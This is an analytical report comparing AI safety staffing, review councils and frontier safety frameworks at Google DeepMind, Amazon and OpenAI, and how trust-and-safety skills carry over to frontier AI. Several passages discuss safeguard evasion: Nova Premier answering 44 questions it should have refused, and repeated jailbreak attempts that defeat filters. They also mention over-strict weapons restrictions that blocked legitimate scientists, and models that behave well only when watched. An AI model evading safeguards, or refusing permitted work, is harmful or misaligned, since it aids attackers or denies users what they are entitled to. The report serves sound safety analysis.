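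The 2024 range for the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams was 30 to 50 people. If that range included none of the 90 people transferred, a count of both groups would put DeepMind's safety staff at 120 to 140 before the transfer and 30 to 50 after it, a fall of 64 to 75 percent. Google's total would not change. The true fall would be different, and probably smaller, because the 2024 range is old and the calculation omits other safety teams. But anyone who compared DeepMind with Anthropic in August and again in October could easily mistake this reorganization for a large cut in safety staffing.

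The opposite mistake is also possible. Google could describe its commitment to safety as undiminished because its total stays the same, even if the testers learned much less about new models than before. Refusing the transfer requests keeps the team together but adds to this risk, because people who believe they can no longer do their jobs well may leave, and Google's rivals were hiring.

### The councils that review models

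In early 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* described two internal councils that examine the company's work. The Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams behind the highest-impact work. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, under DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, works with the first council on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

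Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is made up of senior people and needs staff to prepare its cases. In 2026, DeepMind advertised for an *Emerging Impacts Manager* to assess the safety performance and likely effects of models and share the analysis with the council. A headcount of safety staff would include this manager but might leave out Ibrahim, whose few hours on the council could affect a release more than a month of the manager's work. DeepMind describes the council's role as evaluating and advising, which is weaker than approving. The description doesn't make clear whether the council can stop a release over the objections of the people building the model.

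The effect of the 2026 changes on the councils is uncertain. King's title suggests that she led the 90-person team. If she did and moved with it, one co-chair of DeepMind's main review council would now work for global affairs. That could give the council more influence in the rest of Google or leave her less informed about Gemini. Legg's council seems less likely to be affected, because the research teams closest to its subject were staying.

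Google can also change what a council does without changing its members or where they sit in the company. In February 2025 it removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A council that checks projects against the Principles would then have had less reason to object to such projects.

### Beside the developers or outside

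Google has justified moving safety teams both into and out of DeepMind by saying it would bring them closer to their work or colleagues. In 2024 it wanted responsible AI researchers closer to the models, and in 2026 it wanted its responsibility teams closer to each other. Both are useful, but the 90-person team had to give up some closeness to the models to be closer to the other responsibility teams.

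Working beside the developers matters a great deal for dangerous-capability tests. A test for weapons knowledge is only informative if the tester gets the model's best performance, which depends on details that developers know first, such as which tools they trained the model to use or which refusals disappear when someone rewords a question. Testers in another department have to know which details to ask for and then get an answer. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with rivals, and a colleague under that kind of pressure will answer the person at the next desk before an email from global affairs.

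Some safety work is very hard to do from outside the team training the model. Microsoft used a single scoring scheme to train MAI-Thinking-1 for both safety and capability, and only someone involved in the training could have adjusted it. Alignment researchers also need to try changes to the training process and observe the results. Leaving the model behavior team in DeepMind was therefore the right decision, whether or not moving the testers was.

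The case for placing safety staff outside DeepMind rests on the pressure to release models. When a flagship model has missed three deadlines, a tester who finds a problem is about to make it miss a fourth. If the tester's promotion depends on the executive whose model is late, the tester will be tempted to call the problem minor. Someone with a different boss has less to lose. A corporate department can also set rules for products that DeepMind doesn't control and for other developers' models, such as the Anthropic models that Google's cloud business sells. That authority would have helped the responsible AI researchers who had to win over product teams one at a time in 2022.

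Global affairs is an odd place to look for independence, though, because its staff argue Google's case to governments and have their own reason to dislike bad news. A finding that Gemini gives real help to someone building a chemical weapon would be inconvenient both for a developer with a launch date and for a lobbyist telling legislators that new rules are unnecessary. The move would replace one conflict of interest with another. The new one may be milder from day to day, because lobbyists don't have a launch deadline to meet, but it could have more influence on what Google publishes.

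Safety and policy already shared an executive within DeepMind, however. Tom Lue, a vice president there, oversees the legal and public policy teams as well as the frontier AI safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. This weakens the objection that the transfer puts safety under policy people for the first time. The loss of contact with developers is the more serious complaint.

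Working inside the lab doesn't guarantee influence either. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to win Dean's support. He resigned in June. More than 580 employees also signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Turner had the access to developers that the transferred staff feared losing, but it gave him little influence over a decision by Google's corporate leadership.

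The choice between access and independence is less sharp than the dispute suggests, because where people work and whom they report to are separate decisions. The testers could keep their desks, system permissions and meetings at DeepMind while their head reported to someone who neither ships Gemini nor lobbies for it, such as a board committee. They would also keep DeepMind's computing power, but a guaranteed period with each model before release and the right to send results to Pichai unedited would matter more. With those two guarantees, the testers could do good work even from global affairs. If they returned to DeepMind without them, they would again see the developers' plans but would still depend on the executive responsible for the launch.

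## Amazon: large fraud and security departments beside a model developer

In 2023 Amazon employed more than 15,000 people to keep counterfeits and fraud out of its online store, over 35 times as many as Microsoft then counted as working on responsible AI. Amazon also has large security teams, many of them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and sells access to AI models through Bedrock. Other staff work on responsible AI, or build and test Amazon's own models, such as Nova.

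| Workforce | Staff, as Amazon states it | Spending, as Amazon states it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-fraud and anti-counterfeit staff in the store | More than 15,000 (2023); "thousands" (2024) | More than $1.2 billion (2023); more than $1 billion (2024) |
| Security and cloud abuse staff | Not stated | Not stated |
| Responsible AI staff | Not stated | Only sums given to outside research |
| Testers of the Nova models | Not stated; ten people signed the two risk reports | Not stated |

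### The 15,000

The figure comes from Amazon's *Brand Protection Report* for 2023 and includes "machine learning scientists, software developers and expert investigators" who protected shoppers, brands, sellers and the store "from counterfeit, fraud and other forms of abuse". Dividing $1.2 billion by 15,000 people gives about $80,000 each, even if none of the money went to software or lawsuits. That is low for a machine learning scientist, so either most of these people do less specialized work or the $1.2 billion excludes some of their wages.

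A year later the wording was vaguer. Amazon had spent "more than a billion dollars" and employed "thousands of people", which could mean 5,000 or 20,000. The change in wording is not evidence of a cut. The 2026 edition also covers organized retail crime, product safety, scams and reviews, according to Retail Insider's *Amazon focused on protecting the shopping experience*, so a new total would not be comparable with the old one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's highlights from that edition include the seizure of more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2025.

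Any of the 15,000 would count toward frontier model safety only for time spent preventing the misuse, theft or loss of control of a frontier model. An investigator who traces networks of fake seller accounts would count for hours spent tracing customers who ask a model for help with a weapon. A scientist who builds fraud detectors would count if one of them ran on requests to a model. Using AI to spot fake handbags does not count, however advanced the AI, because it makes the store safer without changing the model.

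Much overlap between the store's fraud staff and frontier work is unlikely because of how Amazon is organized. The executive who signed its report for 2024 ran Worldwide Selling Partner Services, which belongs to the store business, while AWS has its own Trust & Safety and Fraud teams for abuse of its cloud. The best estimate of the store department's contribution to frontier work is close to zero. One in a thousand of its staff would be 15 full-time equivalents, as many as the 2025 field analysis attributed to OpenAI for technical safety research, but there is no evidence for even that share. The investigators could help in an emergency if Amazon had trained them and given them access to the right systems beforehand.

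### Security and responsible AI staff

Amazon's security teams are easier to count as AI safety staff than its fraud teams. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework describes four operations centers around the world that hand over to each other every six hours, and a threat intelligence team that tracks dozens of advanced hacking groups. It also says the threat intelligence, Trust & Safety and insider threat teams are building ways to track how such attackers try to get around the security of AI models. These teams therefore spend some of their time on frontier safety, but the framework doesn't say how many people they have or how much of their time this takes. Amazon also calls security "job zero" for all employees and makes every engineering team responsible for the security of what it builds, a description too broad to separate security staff from everyone else.

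Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing with the OECD, describes a central responsible AI governance team that coordinates teams across the company. Those teams write requirements for product developers and check their progress. The report gives no staff numbers, but it lists support for outside research. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded a three-year, $20 million program on fairness in AI. Amazon also committed $5 million in computing credits to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute and £5 million to the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute. These two commitments are the closest to frontier safety, and together they equal about 1 percent of what Amazon's store spent on fighting fraud and counterfeits in 2023.

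Amazon Artificial General Intelligence built Nova Premier, according to Amazon's technical report on the model. A group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI wrote the risk evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite. The first evaluation lists seven authors and the second lists eight, with five people on both lists. Author lists are a poor measure of the group's size because they can include managers and omit most of the people who ran the tests.

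### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its framework around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it gave Amazon feedback on the draft.) The framework sets one threshold for each of three risks:

- **Weapons.** The model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
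- **Cyberattacks.** The model enables a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation.
- **Automated AI research.** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, only help beyond what public research and existing tools offer counts.

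Amazon's thresholds are high. Meaningful help in developing a known threat is enough for a "high" weapons rating at Microsoft, but it might not reach Amazon's threshold because it falls far short of reliable production and deployment. Amazon's framework has no lower level that would require extra safeguards sooner.

Amazon tests its models in two steps. A "maximal capability evaluation" is meant to find the most a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the model's safeguards work. Both use automated benchmarks, expert red teams from inside and outside the company, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources. Amazon runs these tests during training, before deployment and before major updates.

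If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluators report it to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the protections and decides on release. Including the chief security officer is a good idea because it informs someone outside the model team of the bad result. But Amazon's framework does not give that officer a veto or define "senior leadership", and a result just short of the threshold goes only through the normal launch review. Amazon's commitment also covers only public deployment, whereas Microsoft commits to pausing development too.

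The framework relies heavily on controls that Amazon built for its whole business to protect model weights. The company checks employees' backgrounds and monitors access to sensitive files for unusual patterns. Staff need a hardware security token and membership in the right permission group to access model data. A second person must approve every code change, and a central security team reviews every AI project. Amazon's Nitro hardware is designed so that even Amazon's own operators cannot get into the machines that train and run models.

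Amazon did most of the engineering behind Nitro for AWS customers in general, so counting only the hours spent on frontier safety would understate Nitro's value to it, as it would for guards at a shared data center. A standalone lab can rent part of this protection, as Anthropic does when it runs models on AWS.

### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon first published results under the framework in July 2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's most capable model was safe for public release, though the details are less reassuring.

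In biology and chemistry benchmarks, Nova Premier improved most on questions about laboratory procedure. It corrected 48 percent of faulty protocols in one multiple-choice test, compared with 34 percent for the earlier Nova Pro. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then asked the model 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts independently scored each answer. The model refused 17 percent of the questions and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the remaining 78 questions directly, including 44 that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

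Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological weapons threshold, and called its analysis limited and exploratory. Amazon's verdict is consistent with this because the threshold is so high. But a model that answers 44 questions it should have refused has weak safeguards, whether or not it crosses the threshold. The exercise also did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

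Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams ran the human part of the cyber tests. They tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that evades detection, and gave it old versions of open-source programs to see whether it would find flaws that developers had since fixed. They judged that it met the safety requirements. Automated tests supported this judgment, since Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on security knowledge but solved no more of 40 hacking challenges. Corporate security staff were clearly doing frontier safety work here, so all the hours they spent on it belong in the count. Krishna and colleagues did not report how many people took part or for how long.

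To test for automated AI research, Amazon gave Nova Premier engineering tasks such as repairing a damaged language model. The model started them sensibly but mostly failed to finish them. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed under pressure to misbehave. Judge models flagged 32.2 percent of Nova Premier agents for review, nearly twice Nova Pro's 17.4 percent, but reviewers found nothing that crossed a threshold. METR examined transcripts from six of the engineering tasks and logs of the simulations, and agreed that the model was below the threshold. It also recommended repeating some tests with the filters switched off, to rule out that the model had more ability than it showed.

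### Nova 2.0 Lite

The next evaluation tested weapons risks more rigorously. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants, none of whom would appear in a count of Amazon's safety staff. Nemesys again placed the model below the overall threshold, but found that it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. This is how outside testing should work, and it is the best evidence that Amazon's process can change a product.

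In the cyber tests, an AI agent running on the model attacked practice networks, first alone and then with human help. Amazon found only a marginal improvement over the human baseline, in cloud security. The framework's threshold is a model that enables a moderately skilled attacker, but one passage refers to a model that enables a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws, which is harder. The final judgment mentions moderately skilled attackers, so the inconsistency may be loose drafting.

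METR again found the model below the threshold for automated research. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, so its agreement with Amazon is more a check of the company's reasoning than an independent test. The full evaluation appeared about eight weeks after the model's release, which AWS dates to December 2, 2025.

Amazon has also bought testing from Alice, whose *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) describes manual red teaming of Nova Premier for safety, fairness, bias and privacy. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the testing is mostly ordinary responsible AI work.

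### From Nova to Ergo

In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model (Constantin, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, 2026). eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) attributes the news to Business Insider. The effect on the Nova Responsible AI group is uncertain. Amazon had also announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, but those totals don't show how many of the jobs were in security, fraud or AI safety.

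The new model, Ergo, came out on December 1, 2026, from a group called Frontier Model Research. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at AWS, presented it, according to 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*. Ergo bears directly on whether Amazon can justify a smaller frontier safety staff on the ground that its models are less capable. Amazon (2026) published these scores:

| Test | Ergo | Best current closed model | Best of two previous-generation closed models |
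|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding test) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test) | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 9.0 |

Ergo is well behind the leaders on everything except the first test. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) ranks it 32nd overall in an index of agent performance. An analyst told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that the model "doesn't leapfrog anyone". So the premise is true, but Ergo also beats the previous generation of closed models on all four tests, and those models needed serious safety testing when they were new.

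Lower capability doesn't make testing much cheaper either. Amazon has to run the tests to learn that a model is below the thresholds, and even its "Lite" model needed a study with nearly 800 participants. Amazon could more plausibly save money by doing less research on how to control models far more capable than its own.

Anyone can also download Ergo's weights under Amazon's own license, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has invited companies to fine-tune and modify the model. Amazon doesn't need to protect the weights from theft, but it can't monitor copies on other people's computers or recall them if a danger turns up later. The remedy for Nova 2.0 Lite's radiological problem, better filters and monitoring, would not work on those copies. Open release therefore shifts safety work to testing before launch, including tests of copies deliberately trained not to refuse requests.

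Amazon could reply that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, scores higher than Ergo on most of the public tests. The framework counts only the help a model adds, and Ergo may add little to what an attacker can do if a stronger model is already free to download. This is a fair defense of a single release but a weak general policy, because each new open model raises the baseline for the next, and models could become steadily more dangerous without any of them crossing the threshold.

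Selling mostly other companies' models is a better argument for having fewer staff in some safety jobs than in others. The framework covers only models that Amazon develops. When AWS offers OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock (クラウド Watch, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026), Amazon can reasonably leave alignment research and most dangerous-capability testing to OpenAI. But selling such a model gives Amazon more work detecting abusive customers and, where it hosts the weights, protecting those weights. Amazon therefore needs fewer alignment researchers than a lab that sells the same range of models, but it may need more security and abuse staff assigned to AI.

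## Which trust-and-safety skills carry over to frontier AI

Google, Microsoft and Amazon can move staff experienced in handling abuse to AI, but this helps only if skills learned on spam, stolen accounts and fake reviews apply to AI. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and biological weapons make a good test, because online platforms have dealt with the first for decades, but few had reason to plan for requests for help with the second. For both, a company has to write a rule, detect violations, review what it detects, act against the user and report to the authorities.

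### Two harms, from rule to report

Legislators have already done much of the **policy** work on CSAM. It is illegal, and US companies that become aware of it must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. A 2024 law also requires them to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Platform teams that move to frontier AI can use these definitions, but they have to extend them to new cases, such as a user who asks a chatbot to play a child in a sexual scene.

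The biological rule is harder to write because most people who ask about pathogens are students, doctors or scientists, and the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Deciding which laboratory questions fall under a ban on helping build biological weapons takes a biologist, ideally one who knows what past weapons programs found difficult, and some of that knowledge is classified. Companies have also been too strict. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who teaches a Stanford course on trust and safety, notes in *AI Safety Part I* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relaxed weapons-related restrictions that had blocked legitimate use. Anthropic has since added stronger limits on dual-use biology to its latest models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

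AI developers can use hash matching, a platform tool for CSAM **detection**, almost unchanged. NCMEC analysts check an image at least three times before adding its hash, a code that works like a fingerprint, to a shared list. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to more than 12.1 million hashes, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Software that compares customers' uploads with the list can also scan training data or pictures that users give to a chatbot, but it can't recognize newly generated images or written requests. AI companies encounter both known and new material. In 2025, excluding Amazon, NCMEC received over 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data, over 30,000 of users trying to generate CSAM from an upload, and over 7,000 of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM.

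No comparable list exists for dangerous biology, because people can phrase the same request in endless ways and a shared library of good examples would itself be dangerous. Developers have to train filters on examples that specialists write for them. Platform staff also lose some of their best clues, because people don't reshare private chatbot conversations. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, explains that a misinformation filter could almost ignore what a post said and rely on how fast and in what pattern people reshared it. Investigators can still spot several accounts acting together, but they depend far more on the text of the conversations.

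The **review** step requires very different skills for the two harms. NCMEC's analysts labeled more than 14.6 million files in 2025 by type of content and the apparent age of the child, which people can learn to do without a science degree. Someone reviewing a biological answer has to judge whether it is correct, whether it is complete enough to use, and whether it adds anything to what is in a textbook. A wrong answer may be harmless, but a layperson can't tell it from a right one. For this reason, Amazon needed three experts to score each of Nova Premier's answers. This is the hardest skill gap for a platform team to fill, because moderators can't learn enough microbiology in a few weeks of training.

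**Enforcement** is much the same in frontier AI as in other trust-and-safety work. Staff close the account, look for others that belong to the same person, preserve the evidence and handle the appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Those bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so very few can have involved weapons. Biological cases take more judgment. Anthropic described five in September 2026, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that they involved researchers doing advanced work with potential dual uses. Anthropic banned the accounts, but an outsider can't tell whether any of these people wanted a weapon.

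**Reporting** CSAM is routine. Companies have a legal duty to report it, a standard form to use, and a recipient, NCMEC, that knows which police force to contact. NCMEC referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement in 2025. Companies have more discretion over reporting biological misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Platform lawyers' experience with warrants is useful in both cases, but for biological misuse a company also needs contacts in security agencies, and preferably a few employees with clearance to hear what those agencies know.

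### Sorting the functions

| Function | How much carries over | What a platform team lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Account enforcement | Nearly all | Little, once someone has identified the dangerous accounts |
| Threat intelligence | Most | Knowledge of weapons and advanced science |
| Incident response | Most | Ways to correct a model's behavior |
| CSAM detection and reporting | Most | Detection of new images and of requests in text |
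| Policy writing | Some | Specialists who can draw lines within legitimate science |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Little | Scientists, safe test material and a measure of how much a model helps |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Almost none | The whole discipline |

Incident response is among the skills that carry over best because the work is similar whatever the product. Responders have to establish what went wrong, whom it affected and what to fix first. A platform team that found its spam filter had been down for a month would go back through the messages the filter missed, much as Anthropic went back through its contractors' conversations.

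A moderator decides whether something breaks a rule, whereas an evaluator of dangerous capabilities estimates how much a model would help someone do harm. Stamos credits Anthropic with pioneering uplift tests and notes that OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as biology and nuclear security, to attack GPT-4 before its release. Platform staff could help with logistics, such as recruiting 800 participants for a study like Amazon's, because many have run experiments on millions of users. But they could not design the tasks or grade the results.

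Alignment research has no counterpart in trust and safety, where the adversary is always a person. A spam filter may work badly, but nobody worries that it behaves well only when its developers are watching. Marketplaces also have no equivalent of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. But some operational skills do carry over to alignment teams. The agent transcripts that Anthropic's monitors pass to human reviewers are in effect a moderation queue, and an experienced operations manager could run it well without being able to explain why an agent misbehaved.

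### Who moved from platforms to labs

Dave Willner joined Facebook in 2008, wrote its first systematic content policies and later built Airbnb's community policy team. He then became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. Ben Nimmo, an investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, led threat intelligence at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

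Anthropic also hired people with trust-and-safety experience. Its former head of Safeguards, Vinay Rao, had built safety systems at Google, Stripe and Airbnb and led analytics and detection at YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*. Colleen Mearn, head of Safeguards enforcement and operations according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*, had run YouTube's policies on dangerous content and medical misinformation.

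The job advertisements fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* lists the post under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". General Catalyst's *Safeguards Account Abuse Lead* asks for at least seven years in trust and safety, risk management or a related field. *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (Magid, 2026) reports that many of the nearly 1,400 people at the profession's main conference in July are now working on AI platforms.

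All four people went into policy, enforcement, detection or investigation, and none into alignment research, as the table would predict. Four careers are a small sample, though, and it leans towards senior people because they are the ones with public biographies. The labs may also have hired from platforms partly because good candidates were available. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft. A standalone lab can therefore quickly hire people with ten or fifteen years of platform experience, and some of them may come from the corporations that are supposed to have the advantage.

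### What the threat reports show

The published investigations are better evidence because they show what these teams can do. Most of the subject matter would be familiar at any social network. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case-study headings, of which four are covert influence operations and three are scams. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a cluster of banned accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

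OpenAI's October 2026 report covers operations that were more successful. A Russian group used ChatGPT to help run the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated this campaign 5 on a six-point impact scale, where few campaigns rise above 1 or 2. An Iranian operation, rated 4, invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

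The Russian case shows how an old skill changes at an AI lab. OpenAI's investigators inferred that the group probably controlled the think tank from reports on wages, hiring and firing for which its members had used ChatGPT. A social network would rarely see an operation's personnel files, but it would see the propaganda spread, which OpenAI had to judge partly from fact-checks and official denials. During protests in Bolivia in May, a fake recording circulated in which a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. OpenAI published its findings in October, and its investigation, though skillful, did not prevent that harm.

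Anthropic's September report moves further from the platforms' usual subjects, covering seven areas of harm that include biological misuse and conventional weapons. *Factbox-How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (Baptista and Vicens, 2026) reports that, in one case, a user in China built software for suppressing air defenses and added 12 targets in Taiwan to a simulation. Anthropic used account information to link the user to Chinese research institutions, including a military academy, and banned the accounts. Linking accounts to an institution is standard platform work, but recognizing that a simulation models the jamming of a missile battery's radar requires knowledge of weapons.

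Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the team's method as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen, which would be familiar to Nimmo's former colleagues at Meta. The last step matters most for an AI developer, because it can use what it learns to change its filters or the model itself. The amount of misuse the teams miss remains unknown, because a company can publish only the cases it finds.

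### Large departments, failed AI products

In 2025 Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in training data. These were nearly three quarters of the reports NCMEC linked to generative AI, and none contained information police could act on. In 2024 Amazon and its subsidiaries filed 64,195 reports in total, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

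Amazon found the abuse material it reported by comparing its training data with hashes of known images. It told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set the software to accept loose matches, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". The reports included neither the file nor its hash. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, says NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026. For months, journalists and senators took the numbers as proof of a surge in AI-made abuse images. Pfefferkorn partly blames NCMEC's form, which has a single checkbox for "Generative AI" that Amazon ticked for matches to existing images.

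Loose matching is a sensible way to clean training data, because wrongly deleting a harmless picture hardly matters, but it is a bad way to decide what to report, because each false alarm takes time from people looking for children in danger. Amazon apparently used one threshold for both purposes. An experienced child-safety team would probably have separated them, and Amazon had access to that experience through its seat on NCMEC's board. Amazon also says its financial support helped NCMEC process reports better in 2025. But people who build datasets may not know the established procedures for illegal content, a gap that eTrade for all's *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety* pointed out after the same conference in 2024.

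NCMEC saw significant improvements in Amazon's reports early in 2026, so the problem was probably poor attention and coordination rather than a lack of skill. NCMEC lists 12 companies for which more than half the reports in 2025 lacked enough information to locate the offense. The list includes Amazon's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI and the chatbot maker Character Technologies, as well as older services such as Zoom and Grindr. OpenAI, a standalone lab, is not on it, although it filed about 75,000 reports in the first half of the year. In this one comparison, OpenAI produced more useful reports than Amazon's AI division, even though it had to build its own reporting function.

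*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) recounts a leaked Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Few companies have more experience writing rules to protect minors, yet Meta failed at this step, which comes before moderation. More moderators would not have helped, because the rule allowed the behavior. The number of child-safety specialists Meta employed matters less here than whether they saw the rule and whether anyone listened to them.

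### Whether the old habits are safe

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on digital safety at TikTok, argues that many problems in AI safety closely resemble ones that trust-and-safety teams spent two decades learning to solve. Her lessons include building safety in from the start, putting experts on children or mental health inside product teams, and publishing failures before someone leaks them. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) goes further, saying that the practices for dealing with AI risks already exist, even if the risks may be new. Stamos thinks the AI safety field is "just discovering" problems that trust-and-safety staff have handled for decades.

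They are right about most of the harm that AI products cause today. The World Economic Forum article focuses mainly on chatbots that encourage self-harm and on abusive images, and it criticizes the debate for dwelling on models and neglecting products. Its case is much weaker for the most severe risks. Vykhrest herself describes alignment, interpretability and autonomous systems as new technical challenges, and Stamos treats the alignment community as separate from the trust-and-safety community, with different questions.

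The more serious disagreement is over whether the habit of detecting and responding to harm carries over. Vykhrest writes that the question is not whether AI causes unintended harm, "but how quickly we detect and respond". That is good advice for scams, where a company can refund the victim and block the next attempt, but poor advice for a biological attack. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reflects a similar concern when it urges Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection and interpretability. Platform teams don't only react, though. TSPA's *Industry Overview*, from the profession's own association, describes a shift toward advising on products during design, and Vykhrest recommends the same.

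Tolerance for small error rates is harder to unlearn. According to the Forum AI essay, most teams show a chatbot's answer while they are still checking it, betting that most answers are fine. The essay describes that bet as probably right, and it is right for an insult or a bad joke. But deleting a working answer about a pathogen achieves nothing once a user has read it. A developer can hold back answers on the few subjects where this matters until the check finishes and show the rest immediately, though biologists would face a short delay.

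Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests. A platform would be delighted with that rate for scams, because it would ruin most scammers' business. But someone who tries 200 times, with an independent 1 percent chance of success each time, gets through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Real attackers also learn from each refusal. Stamos cites a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defenses this way and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

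Account enforcement, an ordinary platform skill, improves these odds a great deal. If half of all blocked attempts lead to an immediate ban, a person's chance of ever getting an answer with one account falls to $0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5)$, or about 2 percent. If the same person can open 20 accounts, the chance rises to about 33 percent. Staff who can recognize a returning user are therefore doing frontier safety work, even if they learned the skill by tracking fake sellers. The bans have to be fast, since a person can make 200 attempts in an afternoon.

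This arithmetic overstates the danger in one respect. An attacker would need many correct answers, as well as materials and laboratory skill, which gives investigators more chances to notice. The arithmetic also leaves out the work that strict filtering creates. Suppose a service has a million harmless conversations about biology a day, and its filter wrongly flags 1 percent of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 10,000 false alarms would take about 208 people working eight-hour days, all of whom would need to understand biology. No social network has a department like that for a lab to draw on. A lab can make the filter more precise, have software do the first review, or, most cheaply, refuse some legitimate scientists without a human ever looking at their case.

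## OpenAI: safety functions built, closed and rebuilt

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and had few users for years. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it was running a mass consumer service. It needed departments to protect and police its users, like those Google and Microsoft had built over decades, and had to hire people for most of them. It has since reorganized its safety teams so often that a description of them goes out of date within a year.

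### Where the functions came from

OpenAI's **trust and safety** work predates ChatGPT. Dave Willner joined from Airbnb in early 2022, when most of OpenAI's customers were software developers. He left in July 2023, by which time ChatGPT was one of the world's most popular online services.

**Threat investigation** is closely related. Ben Nimmo joined the investigators from Meta. In May 2024 they published their first report on covert influence operations, which described five. OpenAI has not said how many people work in either function.

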